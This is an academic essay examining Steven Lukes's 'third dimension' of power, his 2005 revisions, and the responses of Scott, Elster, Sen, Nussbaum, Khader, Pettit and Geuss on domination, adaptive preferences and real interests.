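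Foucault's defenders usually take a more moderate position. In Clegg, Flyvbjerg and Haugaard's *Reflections on phronetic social science*, a published dialogue, Bent Flyvbjerg answers the complaint that Foucault had no right to criticise anything because he offered no foundation for his norms. Flyvbjerg replies that nobody has shown that universal norms exist, and that Jürgen Habermas, who called Foucault's work relativistic, has not grounded his own norms either. He adds that people can act on norms without such a foundation, as Foucault did. Flyvbjerg and Stewart Clegg prefer criticism that starts from a local situation and exposes the domination in it, and they think the search for universal principles has itself encouraged domination.

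Mark Haugaard tests this position in the dialogue with a story from Flyvbjerg's career. Flyvbjerg had studied how powerful groups in the Danish city of Aalborg bent a plan for its centre to their own purposes. During a radio debate, the alderman responsible for planning said that Flyvbjerg's numbers were wrong. Flyvbjerg sent him the raw data and asked him to identify the errors. Three weeks later the data came back with a message that the alderman's staff had found none. Haugaard argues that Flyvbjerg was relying on a truth that his opponents had to accept even though it did not suit them, which is exactly what Foucault's followers tend to doubt.

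The story is a good answer to the view that power decides every question of fact. It is less helpful about interests, because the alderman could have accepted every number and still believed that the plan was good for Aalborg. Haugaard does not entirely agree with Lukes. He thinks social critics succeed when they put into words something people already half know from their daily lives, and fail when those people do not recognise what they say as true.

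In its strong form, then, the argument from power would defeat every standard of real interests, including any that a critic of power might use, but it would also defeat itself. The moderate form is more credible and mainly weakens Lukes's test. It shows that no choice reveals a self formed without other people, so "relative autonomy" can only mean that some people are freer than others to question what formed them. The moderate form matters least for claims about particular harms, since the dust in the steelworker's lungs is there even if doctors taught him what to count as healthy.

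## What Lukes gave up and kept in 2005

In the second edition, Lukes reprinted his 1974 definition of power, which made harm to B's interests part of what power is, and then called it "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects" (p. 109). He found five faults in it. Correcting them narrowed his subject to domination, and he needed a new account of what is wrong with domination.

### Five faults

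The definition covers only the exercise of power. Lukes now says that power is a capacity, which people can have without using it. He calls equating power with its exercise the "exercise fallacy" and thinks Dahl committed it too, by equating power with winning. Equating power with the means to it, such as weapons, is just as wrong, since the United States had weapons but did not get its way in Vietnam. The correction helps with the case of Gary, where Crenson thought U.S. Steel's reputation had been enough to keep air pollution off the political agenda. An observer can now say that the company had power over the city without identifying anything it did.

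The definition also leaves out any power that is not power over somebody. The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza used the Latin *potentia* for the power of people and things to exist and act, and *potestas* for the power one person has over another. Lukes treats *potestas* as one kind of *potentia*. On his broader definition, agents are powerful if they can bring about significant effects by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse (p. 65).

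The essay had also assumed that power over people always harms them, and so amounts to domination. Lukes now gives teachers, sports coaches and conductors as counterexamples. Players in an orchestra do what the conductor tells them and usually play better for it. He therefore treats whether A's power is bad for B as a separate question, as Dahl and Baldwin had wanted. But he still uses interests in his definition, to decide which effects are significant.

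He also admitted that he had barely explained in the essay what interests are, and had written as though each person's interests never conflicted. In 2005 he distinguished people's preferences, voiced or unvoiced, from their *welfare interests*, such as health and shelter, which they need whatever they want from life, and both from the aims and commitments that make up a worthwhile life for the person living it (pp. 81–82). The steelworker may prefer to keep the mill open, need clean air, and care most about putting his children through college. An observer who says that the smoke is against his interests therefore has to specify which interests.

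The last fault is that the definition covers only two actors, A and B. Lukes points out that even in a marriage, domination may affect only some of what the couple do together, and it may run in either direction. He says that a fuller account would include many actors with divergent interests, but he mostly acknowledges this fault without correcting it. He also continues to attribute power only to individuals and groups who can act, and not to social structures. Hayward (2006), in *On Power and Responsibility*, objects that this sharp distinction leaves out many social constraints that make people unequal and less free. Townshend (2007), reviewing *Power, A Radical View*, imagines an employer who sacks a worker and says that the market left no choice. If that were true, Lukes would count it as a limit on the employer's power, but the distinction does not help the worker.

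These are large concessions, and Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argues that they undermine the position Lukes still wants to defend. He thinks Lukes could rescue it by realising that he is not using a concept of power at all. He is partly right, because the 1974 essay was about why people put up with what harms them, and knowing what the powerful can do does not explain that. Lukes half agrees, since he says he had really defined "the securing of compliance to domination". The disagreement is then partly about a label, and the more important question is whether his account of domination is any good.

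### Living as one's nature and judgement dictate

The sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. Lukes rejects this definition because it covers an orchestra conductor as well as a slave-owner. The political scientist Ian Shapiro proposed that domination arises only from illegitimate power, which excludes the conductor. Lukes replies that if legitimacy depends on what people believe, this also excludes power over people who sincerely accept a master, the people he was worried about.

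Lukes takes his account of domination from Spinoza, who wrote that people are free in so far as they can live as their "own nature and judgment dictate". For Lukes, power over others is domination if it makes them less free to live in this way. Spinoza also listed ways to hold someone in one's power. Chaining or disarming them controls only the body. Frightening them or binding them by favours controls the mind as well, but only while the fear or hope lasts. The last method is to dupe them, so that their judgement depends on the person who deceives them. The third dimension of power belongs with this method, because dupes do not feel that anyone controls them.

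On what Lukes calls the *minimal view*, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their doing what they prefer, however they came to prefer it. A contented servant is perfectly free on this view. Lukes answers that it also matters whether her preferences are her own, and that one measure of freedom is how far people control their choices. But he accepts that adherents of the minimal view can "defensibly" hold that domination consists only of external coercion and constraint (p. 123), and this is one reason he still calls domination an essentially contested concept.

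Lukes adds *internal* constraints, which work through people's own beliefs and desires, to the external constraints of the minimal view. His best example is Mill's account of Victorian marriage in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill thought that the masters of other slaves relied on fear, whereas men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one". A wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure, and could hope for social standing only through him. Girls therefore had good reason to make themselves attractive to men, and their educators made this the chief aim of their upbringing. Men then presented meekness and submission as essential to being attractive, so a woman who had learned this lesson well would submit without being forced.

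Mill's account is persuasive partly because the internal constraint depends so heavily on the external one. The law and the economy rewarded submissiveness, so an observer can check whether it declines as women acquire property and jobs. Mill also recognised that a growing number of women saw clearly what was being done to them, which suggests that the training worked unevenly.

Lukes complains that words like "socialization" and "internalization" are often used in place of an explanation of how such training works. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered an explanation. He argued that people acquire a *habitus*, a set of dispositions so deeply learned that they show in how someone stands, walks and talks. Because these habits operate below the level of conscious thought, the social order that produced them seems natural. Lukes admires Bourdieu's observations but doubts that the "inscription"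 of society in bodies is more than a metaphor. He also thinks it likely that decades of feminism have changed how young women hold and use their bodies, in which case the habits are easier to change than Bourdieu supposed.

The new account also changes Lukes's position on paternalism. In 1974 he had resisted the idea that controlling people who object is always against their real interests. Now that he treats domination as a loss of freedom, he is readier to say that a law can both benefit people and dominate them. He suggests that perhaps people who won't wear seat belts "just need to be dominated" (p. 85), and he could say the same of a smoke ordinance in Gary. This position is more candid than his earlier talk of power that annihilates itself. But it fits badly with his statement on the next page that domination bears negatively on the interests of those subject to it, unless he means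 only some of their interests.

### Scott: the dominated are pretending

The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott doubted that there was much willing submission to explain. His book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) begins with an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Scott called what subordinates say and do in front of their superiors the *public transcript*, and what they say among themselves the *hidden transcript*. Historians mostly have the public one, in which slaves and serfs appear to endorse their own subordination. In the slave quarters, Scott found people hoping for deliverance and celebrating bandits and martyrs. Even in public they made disguised criticisms of their masters through rumours, folktales, songs and jokes.

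Scott distinguished a thick version of the theory he was attacking, in which the dominated believe in the values that justify their position, from a thin version, in which they merely think that position is natural and inevitable. He rejected both for slavery, serfdom and untouchability. Against the thin version, he argued that slaves and peasants often imagined a world in which the ranks were reversed or abolished, and rebelled fairly often, though they nearly always lost. If they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful. He made exceptions for people with a real prospect of moving up and for those with nowhere to talk privately, such as the inmates of thought-reform camps.

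Lukes accepts most of this evidence but not what Scott infers from it. Nearly all of it comes from openly coercive societies, and Scott himself says that coercion tends to keep people from complying willingly. Consent may be more common where coercion is milder and inequality harder to see. Scott also recommends interpreting compliance as tactical when the only evidence is public, which assumes the conclusion he needs to prove. People may also be sincere and pretending at once, or begin by pretending and come to believe.

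Lukes contrasts Scott's slaves with Nietzsche's, who are just as calculating. Because they are too weak to retaliate, they call their weakness goodness and their lowliness humility, and eventually their values become everybody's morality. Lukes acknowledges that this is polemic, not ethnography, but it does show that self-interest can lead people to adopt a value as well as to fake one. He adds that most of the world's religions have at some time taught the powerless, especially women, to accept their place.

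Lukes's replies show that Scott has not disproved willing submission, but they don't show how common it is. In *On the Second Edition of Lukes' Third Face*, Shapiro (2006) similarly accepts that Lukes has established that such power is possible. He thinks the interesting question is how often and under what conditions it operates, which only empirical research can settle. Scott's work makes that research harder, because public deference is now very weak evidence of consent. An observer would want to know what people say among friends, when they have nothing to fear. If the servant tells her sister in private, over many years, that she is content, that is much stronger evidence than anything she says to her employer.

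### Elster: nobody can make people resigned on purpose

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, agreed that people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he compared such people to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. But he thought this change happened in people's own minds without their noticing, and he denied that the powerful could plausibly cause it.

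Elster criticized a passage in the 1974 essay that describes getting others to have the desires you want them to have as the supreme exercise of power. He found it ambiguous. It might mean that subjects are resigned because their resignation is useful to their rulers. But that usefulness does not explain the resignation unless somebody can identify a mechanism that connects them. Or it might mean that rulers set out to make their subjects resigned. Elster thought this implausible because resignation is "essentially" a by-product, a state that nobody can produce by aiming at it. Sleep is similar, since trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake.

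Lukes sees no reason to believe that resignation is like this, and he seems to be right. The examples that make Elster's idea attractive are mostly of people trying to produce a state in themselves. Nobody can fall asleep by an effort of will, but a mother can deliberately sing her child to sleep. Likewise, an employer may be able to bring up a servant to be resigned even if the servant could not have talked herself into it.

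Lukes also insists that power need not be deliberate, and that a mechanism of the kind Elster demands may well exist. Suppose employers keep submissive servants and dismiss resentful ones. Poor families notice, and raise their daughters to be submissive so that they will find work. The employers benefit from this upbringing and their hiring sustains it, though none of them need have planned it. Dowding (2006), who disagrees with Lukes about much else, offers some support in *Three-Dimensional Power*. He argues that people have no privileged access to their own reasons for acting, so an observer may explain their behaviour in ways they would not recognise. They can therefore acquiesce in their own domination. He adds that it matters morally whether those who dominate them know what they are doing.

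As evidence that wants and complaints do shrink, Lukes cites a survey that the economist Amartya Sen made well known. In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, researchers asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. The gap is hard to explain if people simply report how they are, but we can't tell from it why the widows answered as they did. Some may have felt well because they had never expected to feel better. Others may have thought it unwise or improper to complain to an official, which is how Scott would interpret their answers.

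Elster also challenged theories of ideology to explain why the oppressed would adopt the ideas of the ruling class when other ideas are available. The usual answer is that the rulers control the schools, churches and newspapers. Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, thinks this is incomplete, because people must also have some reason to accept what these institutions offer. He suggests that the oppressed benefit from believing the ruling ideas. Pretending to believe would be enough to avoid persecution, but sincere belief also lets people keep their self-respect and motivates them to do as well as they can within the limits others have set.

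This fits Mill's wives fairly well, since a woman who sincerely valued meekness probably had an easier marriage than one who faked it. But it also means that a false belief can serve some of a person's interests while damaging others. Kogelmann concludes that critics may harm people by talking them out of such beliefs. Lukes could not have made sense of this in 1974, when he wrote as if each person had a single set of interests. His 2005 view can make sense of it, but he then needs to explain which interests matter more.

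### What became of real interests

Lukes quotes Benton's objections to the test of relative autonomy at length but does not answer them one by one. He says that they become less serious if real interests are "a function of one's explanatory purpose, framework and methods", which must themselves be justified (p. 148), and that no single list of interests will be final.

Przeworski, for example, wants to explain why workers under capitalism compromise with their employers, and for that purpose real interests are material ones. Dowding, who studies how people choose among the options open to them, takes real interests to be people's *best interests*, which a poor set of options can frustrate even when everyone chooses sensibly. Lukes applies this to Gary. If the steelworkers have to choose between clean air and their jobs, their best interest is in having both. That would require pollution controls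 throughout the United States, so that no town suffered for cleaning its air before the others. This is a much better answer to Baldwin than the bracketed assumption of 1974, because Lukes now takes the trade-off seriously and asks who could have removed it.

But the people in these examples need not be mistaken. Przeworski holds that the workers' consent corresponds to their real interests. Dowding's steelworkers may understand their position perfectly and wish it were better. When Lukes needs a standard for people whose wants may have been shaped by power, he cites secluded women in northern India and says their way of life denies them central human capabilities. That is a claim about what is good for people, and explaining the women's behaviour does not require it to be true.

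Explanatory purposes are the wrong basis for an accusation of domination. A historian can explain a monastery's discipline by the monks' interest in salvation without believing that anyone is saved, and the explanation leaves open whether the abbot harmed them. If one framework implies that U.S. Steel worked against its employees' real interests and another implies that it did not, Lukes cannot plausibly say that the company dominated them in the first framework only, so he has to choose between the two. If he chooses by asking what matters most in a human life, he makes the value judgement that the appeal to explanation seemed to avoid.

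He keeps part of the older test. He treats the women's groups in Andhra Pradesh as evidence of what people come to think when they have more freedom, provided that no "third source" of pressure was acting on the members. This condition at least means that a researcher can look for the other influences that worried Benton.

### The power to mislead

Lukes also kept the term "false consciousness", though he concedes that it has a lot of unwelcome history. He says it should refer to a "power to mislead", not to anyone's privileged access to the truth (p. 149). This power ranges from censorship and disinformation to subtler methods, such as encouraging people to reason badly or presenting an arrangement as natural when it could be otherwise. Another method is to treat adults as children until their judgement weakens, as Torvald treats his wife Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Lukes thinks the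 effects of this power are always partial. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Herbert Marcuse described a society where the mass media promoted a single way of thinking almost without opposition. Lukes replies that nobody outside dystopian fiction has so much power over what others think.

The new definition is an improvement because a researcher who suspects a company of misleading a town can look for a suppressed report or a planted article without first diagnosing the townspeople. But it covers less than the old one. If Kogelmann is right that people sometimes adopt comforting illusions because they need them, some false consciousness may not come from anyone's power to mislead.

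The definition also does not free Lukes from having to say what people's interests are. If U.S. Steel had spread a flattering legend about its founder, the town's residents would have been wrong about him but no worse off. Leiter argues that ideological beliefs are false in a way that goes against the interests of those who accept them. Lukes needs a similar condition, and he supplies it when he says that the third dimension operates where misleading people goes against their interests (p. 13).

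Lukes defended the term again in his essay "In Defense of 'False Consciousness'". In an abstract in *Looking For Like-ness* (2011), the legal theorist Bernard Harcourt objected that Lukes treats false consciousness and Foucault's regimes of truth as if one had to choose between them, whereas Harcourt sees important resemblances. But Lukes has a reason to keep them apart, because he cannot accuse anyone of misleading people if every society's truths are equally products of power.

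### A retreat, and a circle

Townshend found Lukes "largely unrepentant", and Lukes plainly was about the existence of the third dimension. Lukes has not changed his mind on this since. In a 2021 exchange, Dowding attributed the willing acquiescence of the dominated to the luck of those who benefit. Lukes replied that it was more likely to be power, which people may reproduce through inaction, without thinking about it, and across generations. The third edition, published the same year, has two new chapters, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". According to the publisher, the new material develops Lukes's theory and illustrates it with empirical cases, which is roughly what Shapiro had asked for. An edition of March 2026 adds another introduction. Circus Bazaar carried Lukes's preface to the republication, in which he reviews his arguments in light of the criticism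 and advises newcomers to start with the first chapter.

On real interests, however, Lukes retreated in 2005. In 1974 he had a definite standard, which was what B would choose under relative autonomy. It had serious defects, but observers who applied it could in principle reach a conclusion they disliked. The 2005 position lets observers choose the sense of "interests" that suits their explanation, so they are much less likely to reach such a conclusion.

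The 1974 test was already circular, with power and interests each depending on the other, and the new account of domination widens the circle. Domination makes people less free to live by their own judgement, but that judgement is their own, or autonomous, only if domination has not distorted it. The account therefore can't settle whether the servant is dominated for someone who doesn't already know. *What's Wrong with Domination?* (2008) makes a related criticism, that Lukes is preoccupied with the condition of being dominated and never adequately defines dominance or the relationship between the dominant and the dominated, which makes it hard to tell domination from social control in general.

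Concepts that depend on one another can still be useful if one of them can be identified independently, as errors of judgement often can. An observer can check whether the smoke contains what the company says it contains, or whether a worker has misunderstood the odds of falling ill, without first deciding who dominates whom. The circularity does no harm in these cases, because the observer can start with the mistake and then work out who caused it and whom it hurt.

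The servant may have made no such mistake. She may know her situation, reason well about it and want only to serve. To say that she is dominated, Lukes must use the other half of Spinoza's phrase and argue that she is not living as her *nature* dictates. He considers whether her nature is just her identity, the sort of person she and those around her take her to be. But a despised group can come to see itself through the eyes of those who despise it, as W. E. B. Du Bois wrote of Black Americans. Lukes concludes that calling such a self-image distorted requires an idea of objective interests "grounded in a theory of human nature" (p. 121). He could break the circle with such a theory, but then what the servant would choose if she were freer would no longer define her real interests and would at most be evidence about them.

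## Standards that do not depend on what people would choose

Lukes never wrote the theory of human nature that he said he needed, and other writers have tried to manage with less. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge people's situation by what they are able to do and be. Philip Pettit considers whether anyone has unchecked power to interfere with them. Raymond Geuss, Bernard Williams and others look at how people came to hold the beliefs that keep them subordinate. An observer using one of these standards need not start by imagining a freer B, although B's wishes eventually become relevant to all of them.

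### What people are able to do and be

Sen calls the things a person does or is *functionings*, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's *capabilities* are the functionings they are really able to achieve. He often compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the person fasting could eat and so has the capability to be well nourished, which the starving person lacks.

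Asking people how they are can be a poor substitute for finding out what they are able to do. According to Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), observers had often remarked that a typical Indian village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it for her whole family. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare might not apply in such societies. Sen disagreed, and wrote that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". A woman who doesn't distinguish her own interests from her family's can still be undernourished, and her way of thinking makes it easier for the family to keep giving her less.

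Some of the evidence requires no interviews. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's average. He linked such gaps to unequal shares of food and medical care. Mothers as well as fathers may have thought these shares were proper, but an observer can estimate the number of missing women without knowing what the parents thought.

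Sen has declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, sets out ten, among them bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum of each. To apply her standard, an observer finds out what a person is actually able to do and be, and compares this with the minimum. Anyone below it is badly off, however contented. But Nussbaum leaves it to people whether to use their capabilities, so she would not make anybody vote or play.

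By this standard, the steelworker in 1950s Gary is badly off if the smoke is ruining his lungs, whether or not it bothers him. But Nussbaum's list also includes the chance to seek work, which he may have only as long as the mill stays open, so he can't learn from the list whether to support a smoke ordinance. Nussbaum does not think that having plenty of one capability makes up for lacking another, so she would conclude that a city fails people if it makes them choose between their health and their livelihood, whichever they choose. Lukes came close to this view in 2005, when he wrote that the steelworkers' best interest lay in having both.

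The contented servant is a harder case. She may have good food, a warm room and an unlocked front door. Nussbaum distinguishes *internal* capabilities, which are a person's own skills and states of mind, from *combined* capabilities, which also require suitable circumstances. A servant who has never handled money or contradicted anyone may lack the internal capability to plan her own life, even if nobody would stop her from leaving. An observer can check whether she is able to manage a budget, describe another way to live or refuse a request. If she can do all of these, has somewhere to go and still stays, her position is like a nun's, and Nussbaum would have no ground for complaint. Some radicals will find this standard too lenient, but it allows evidence to show that an observer has misjudged her.

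The standard does not show who is responsible for a deprivation. A village may lack clean water because a landlord diverted the stream, because officials ignored the village or because it did not rain, and the villagers fall equally short of the standard in each case. To accuse somebody of exercising power, an observer still has to show the causal half of Lukes's claim, that A did something to B or could have prevented the harm.

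### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Nussbaum needs a list partly because people's wants adjust to what they can get. Philosophers call a want that has adjusted to poor options an *adaptive preference*. Elster distrusted such wants because people form them without noticing. Nussbaum replies that many are harmless. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and short men give up on professional basketball. The psychology is the same when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, or when a serf loses interest in political equality, so psychology alone can't separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Nussbaum thinks the difference lies in whether people have a right to what they gave up, as they do to political equality but not to being an opera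 star.

The best-known evidence for adaptation is the Bengal survey that Lukes took from Sen, and it is weaker than it looks. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried it out near Calcutta, and the original report is probably Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Lukes gives the share of widowers ill or in indifferent health as 48.5% and Nussbaum gives it as 45.6%, but both give 2.5% for widows. Nussbaum adds that no widow described her health as "indifferent", so all of the 2.5% must have said they were ill.

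The most likely explanation of the discrepancy is that 45.6% of widowers called their health indifferent, another 2.9% said they were ill, and Nussbaum gave the first figure as the total for both answers. If so, widows and widowers reported being ill at almost the same rate, 2.5% against 2.9%, and nearly all of the famous gap comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent".

That is still compatible with resignation, since people have more room to decide whether their health is indifferent than whether they have a fever. But nearly half the widowers called their health indifferent and none of the widows did. With a gap that wide, the interviewers may have put the question differently to the two groups, or male relatives may have answered for the widows. The men may also have been in worse health. Widowers in Bengal often remarried and Hindu widows seldom did, so the men who were still widowers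 were probably older or frailer than most, while some of the widows were young women who had lost much older husbands.

Sen's conclusion also depends on the widows having been in poor health. Nussbaum relies on the general point that Indian widows tend to be badly deprived of food and medical care. *Widowhood and poverty in rural India* (1997) found no evidence, in later figures for household spending per head, that widows were concentrated in poor households. But such figures do not show who within a household gets enough to eat, which was Sen's main concern. Someone would have had to examine the widows who answered the question to settle the matter.

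Later researchers made similar comparisons. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's self-reports with diagnostic tests of the same people, and found that the self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) used a national survey from 1995–96 that also recorded disabilities and other objective signs of ill health, and found that the region where women lived generally affected how they perceived their health. Richer Indians report more illness than poorer ones, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, although death rates are typically higher among the poor.

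Sen was therefore right that complaints can be a bad measure of health, but people who don't complain haven't necessarily lowered their expectations. Hypertension usually has no symptoms, so a woman who doesn't report it may never have seen a doctor. The Bengal survey is a striking illustration, but it is weak evidence that power had shaped what widows wanted.

### The women outside Mahabubnagar

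Nussbaum's own interviews come closer to what Lukes needs, because they concern people before and after a change. In a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water in their village. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, "as if in chorus", that they were cleaner now. She reports that they would not choose to go back.

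This is only moderately good evidence of adaptation. Nussbaum learned about the women's earlier attitudes after the programme had changed them, and people sometimes misremember what they used to feel. Scott would also ask who else was listening when the women praised a government programme in chorus to a foreign visitor. And a woman who isn't angry about dirty water may still prefer clean water. If somebody had offered the village a clean well a year earlier, the women would very probably have used it. The programme may have changed what they thought they could demand more than what they wanted.

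Nussbaum's other cases suggest that this distinction matters. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were painful and bad, but believed women had to put up with them. Jayamma did heavier work at a brick kiln than the men did, for less pay and with no chance of promotion, and did not think this wrong at all. Nussbaum concludes that awareness can come in two stages. People first have to see that their situation is bad, as Vasanti already did, and then that they have a right to a better one.

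Lukes's scheme has no clear place for Vasanti. She was unhappy, so power had not made her content, but she had no grievance in the sense of a complaint against someone who owed her better. Many people whom observers have called contented were probably in her position. They knew that something hurt, but it had not occurred to them that anyone was to blame. An observer can help such people by relying on their own judgment of what is good for them.

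### Adapted wants and autonomy

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, uses examples from development work to argue that there are deep problems with the view that adapted wants are defective because people did not form them autonomously. On this view, an observer could identify such wants by studying how they arose, without defending any view of the good life. Khader accepts that the view is attractive because it seems to respect people with different values.

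One problem is that how autonomously people form a preference does not determine whether it harms them. Most people acquire their language, religion and taste in food without much reflection, but that alone is no reason for a development agency to investigate. A woman may think carefully about her marriage and decide to eat last because her husband's goodwill matters more to her than eating enough. Her decision may be as autonomous as most people's decisions and still leave her malnourished.

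Outsiders also misread trade-offs as adaptation. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's later book, the reviewer suggests that a woman who risks dying from HIV may be choosing the lesser evil, since the alternative could be starvation or assault much sooner. Another mistake on Khader's list is "confusing difference with deprivation", when outsiders fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a good one. Khader proposes that would-be helpers deliberate with people about what prevents them from living a life they would consider flourishing.

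If Khader is right, Lukes was wrong to rely so heavily on autonomy. Even though the woman who eats last is still hungry, his test of relative autonomy would find that she is not acting against her real interests, provided she had thought it over freely enough. The argument also weakens the charge of condescension, because a critic who says she is malnourished is not claiming that she reasons badly and has no reason to exclude her from decisions about what to do.

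However, the critic then needs a defence of the list. Nussbaum offers an independent philosophical argument for hers, but she also gives people's desires a limited role in justifying it. She expects the list largely to match what people would want if they were well informed and unintimidated, and she treats the approval of the women in Andhra Pradesh as relevant. It is less clear what she would say if women tried the life she recommends and went back to their old one. If she would keep the item they rejected on the list, their approval adds little to its justification. If she would drop it, the standard partly depends on what people would choose. Dropping it seems better, and this hardly threatens items such as health, which people rarely give up except to get or keep something else.

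### Living at another's mercy

In *A Doll's House*, Torvald adores Nora and lets her do nearly everything she likes. Pettit uses their marriage to explain why being left alone is not enough for freedom. A husband of that period had the legal power to overrule his wife, so Nora did as she liked only because Torvald allowed it. In Pettit's terms, one person *dominates* another if the first has a power to interfere in the second person's choices and the second does not control that power. This is true even if the power is never used and the dominated person does not mind it.

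An observer who applies this standard first lists the choices that matter in B's life, such as where to work, whom to marry and what to say in public. The observer then finds out, for each one, who could block it and whether B, a court, a union or a rival employer could stop or penalise them. B is dominated wherever somebody could interfere with impunity. In Gary, U.S. Steel had recognised a union in 1937, so by the 1950s a foreman could not easily sack a man out of spite. But a worker who wanted to speak against the company at a public meeting might still have had reason to fear being passed over for promotion. These are facts about law, money and custom, and an observer can study them without knowing what the worker wants.

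Pettit's argument that freedom does not depend on what people want draws partly on Berlin. If people were free whenever nothing frustrated their wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Berlin thought this absurd, because the cell would still be locked. Pettit adds the case of a prisoner who flatters the guard into letting him out. He argues that if people cannot free themselves by adapting their wants, they cannot do it by ingratiating themselves with the powerful either. On his view, the prisoner is free only if the door would be open whatever he or the guard wanted.

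The argument about flattery is less convincing than the one about adaptation, because the flatterer does get out. Pettit's critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer say that unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. But even they can accept that a contented servant is unfree if her employers *would* stop her from leaving. Everyone in this dispute agrees that she cannot make herself free just by being content.

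B's interests have been harder to leave out than B's wants. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit objected to *arbitrary* power, by which he meant power whose holder is not forced to take account of the interests and ideas of the people affected. To apply that definition, an observer must know what B's interests are. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he relied instead on whether B controls the interference. This is simpler, but B can have formal control without being able to use it. A servant may have a legal right to complain to a magistrate but be unable to imagine using it, because her employers have taught her that decent girls don't. Pettit counts deception and the non-rational shaping of desires as interference, but to apply that idea to her upbringing, an observer needs to know which ways of shaping a child's desires are acceptable.

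Pettit's standard also misses harm that nobody had the power to impose. In December 1952, smog killed at least 4,000 people in London, and much of it came from ordinary household fires. The smoke was as bad for Londoners' lungs as any steel company's, but no householder dominated anybody by lighting a fire. Nussbaum's list covers this harm. Pettit can fairly reply that bad air is a different evil from domination, and that a theory of power needs to explain only domination. Lukes might add that the government had the power to restrict coal fires, and did so in 1956.

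The reply is less satisfying when the harm lies in how people see themselves. Sen cites Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, another town in Andhra Pradesh. Their lace was sold on the world market, but because they made it at home, they saw themselves as housewives filling spare time, and they could not bargain for a just wage. The exporters profited from this belief and encouraged it by how they recruited. But husbands, neighbours and the women themselves also kept it going, and probably no single group could have ended it.

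Sen describes how such disadvantages reproduce themselves. A woman with little schooling has less to fall back on if her marriage fails, so she gets a worse share of what the household has, and her daughters may get a worse chance of schooling and paid work as a result. Each family may be responding sensibly to what it expects from the others. An observer looking only for a dominator might identify the husband in each household but miss why husbands are in such a strong position.

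The opposite objection is that, by this standard, domination is everywhere. Thomas Simpson argues that enough of a person's neighbours, acting together, could always overpower them, whatever the law provides. If that possibility alone counts as domination, nobody has ever been free. Pettit therefore has to distinguish neighbours who could form a gang from a group that already exists and can act as one. The distinction is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about how organised people must be before their power counts.

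### How people came to believe it

Suppose one husband keeps newspapers from his wife, while another reads them with his wife and argues with her about politics. Both women may end up agreeing with their husbands. A *process test* distinguishes the two agreements by how they came about, and doesn't require deciding whether either woman is right.

Geuss set out a test of this kind in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of Habermas and the Frankfurt School. The test is whether people would keep a belief if they knew how they had come to hold it. Suppose the steelworker believes that a smoke ordinance would close the mill. An observer traces the belief to a warning in the local paper, finds that the company's publicist made it up, and tells the steelworker. If he drops the belief, it was unacceptable by his own standards. If he checks the company's accounts and concludes that the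 ordinance would indeed close the mill, he now has a better reason for the same belief.

The test still depends on what people would do, so in that respect it resembles Lukes's. But it changes only their knowledge of where a belief came from, so an observer does not have to imagine a steelworker without a steel company. The observer can often actually carry out the test, at least where the history of the belief is known.

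Geuss's test concerns what the steelworker is justified in believing, which depends partly on where he got the belief. A publicist who invents a warning may happen to be right, but the steelworker has lost his reason for believing it and needs another. Geuss can therefore answer philosophers who might object that the origin of a belief has nothing to do with its truth, and that rejecting a belief because of its origin is the "genetic fallacy".

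The test works less well for deep and early influences. If the servant learns that her employers taught her to value service because it suited them, she may answer that she has always known this, that they were right, and that she is grateful. She is judging the history of her beliefs by standards that have the same history. Geuss contrasted two responses to this problem. Habermas thought that all speakers are committed to certain standards of free discussion, whatever they say. Theodor Adorno, of the older Frankfurt School, thought that critics can appeal only to the standards that people in a particular society happen to have. The servant may pass the test on Adorno's view but might fail it on Habermas's, though somebody would have to persuade her that she had been committed to his standards all along.

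Williams pointed out, in the posthumous *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), that people in power usually offer some justification for it and cite their subjects' acceptance of that justification. He held that this acceptance does not count if the power itself produced it. To apply the rule, an observer identifies what people accept and investigates whether they would accept it if the power had not taught them to. If a servant believes in her employers' authority only because they used that authority to make her believe in it, they can't cite her belief in their defence, even if she never changes her mind.

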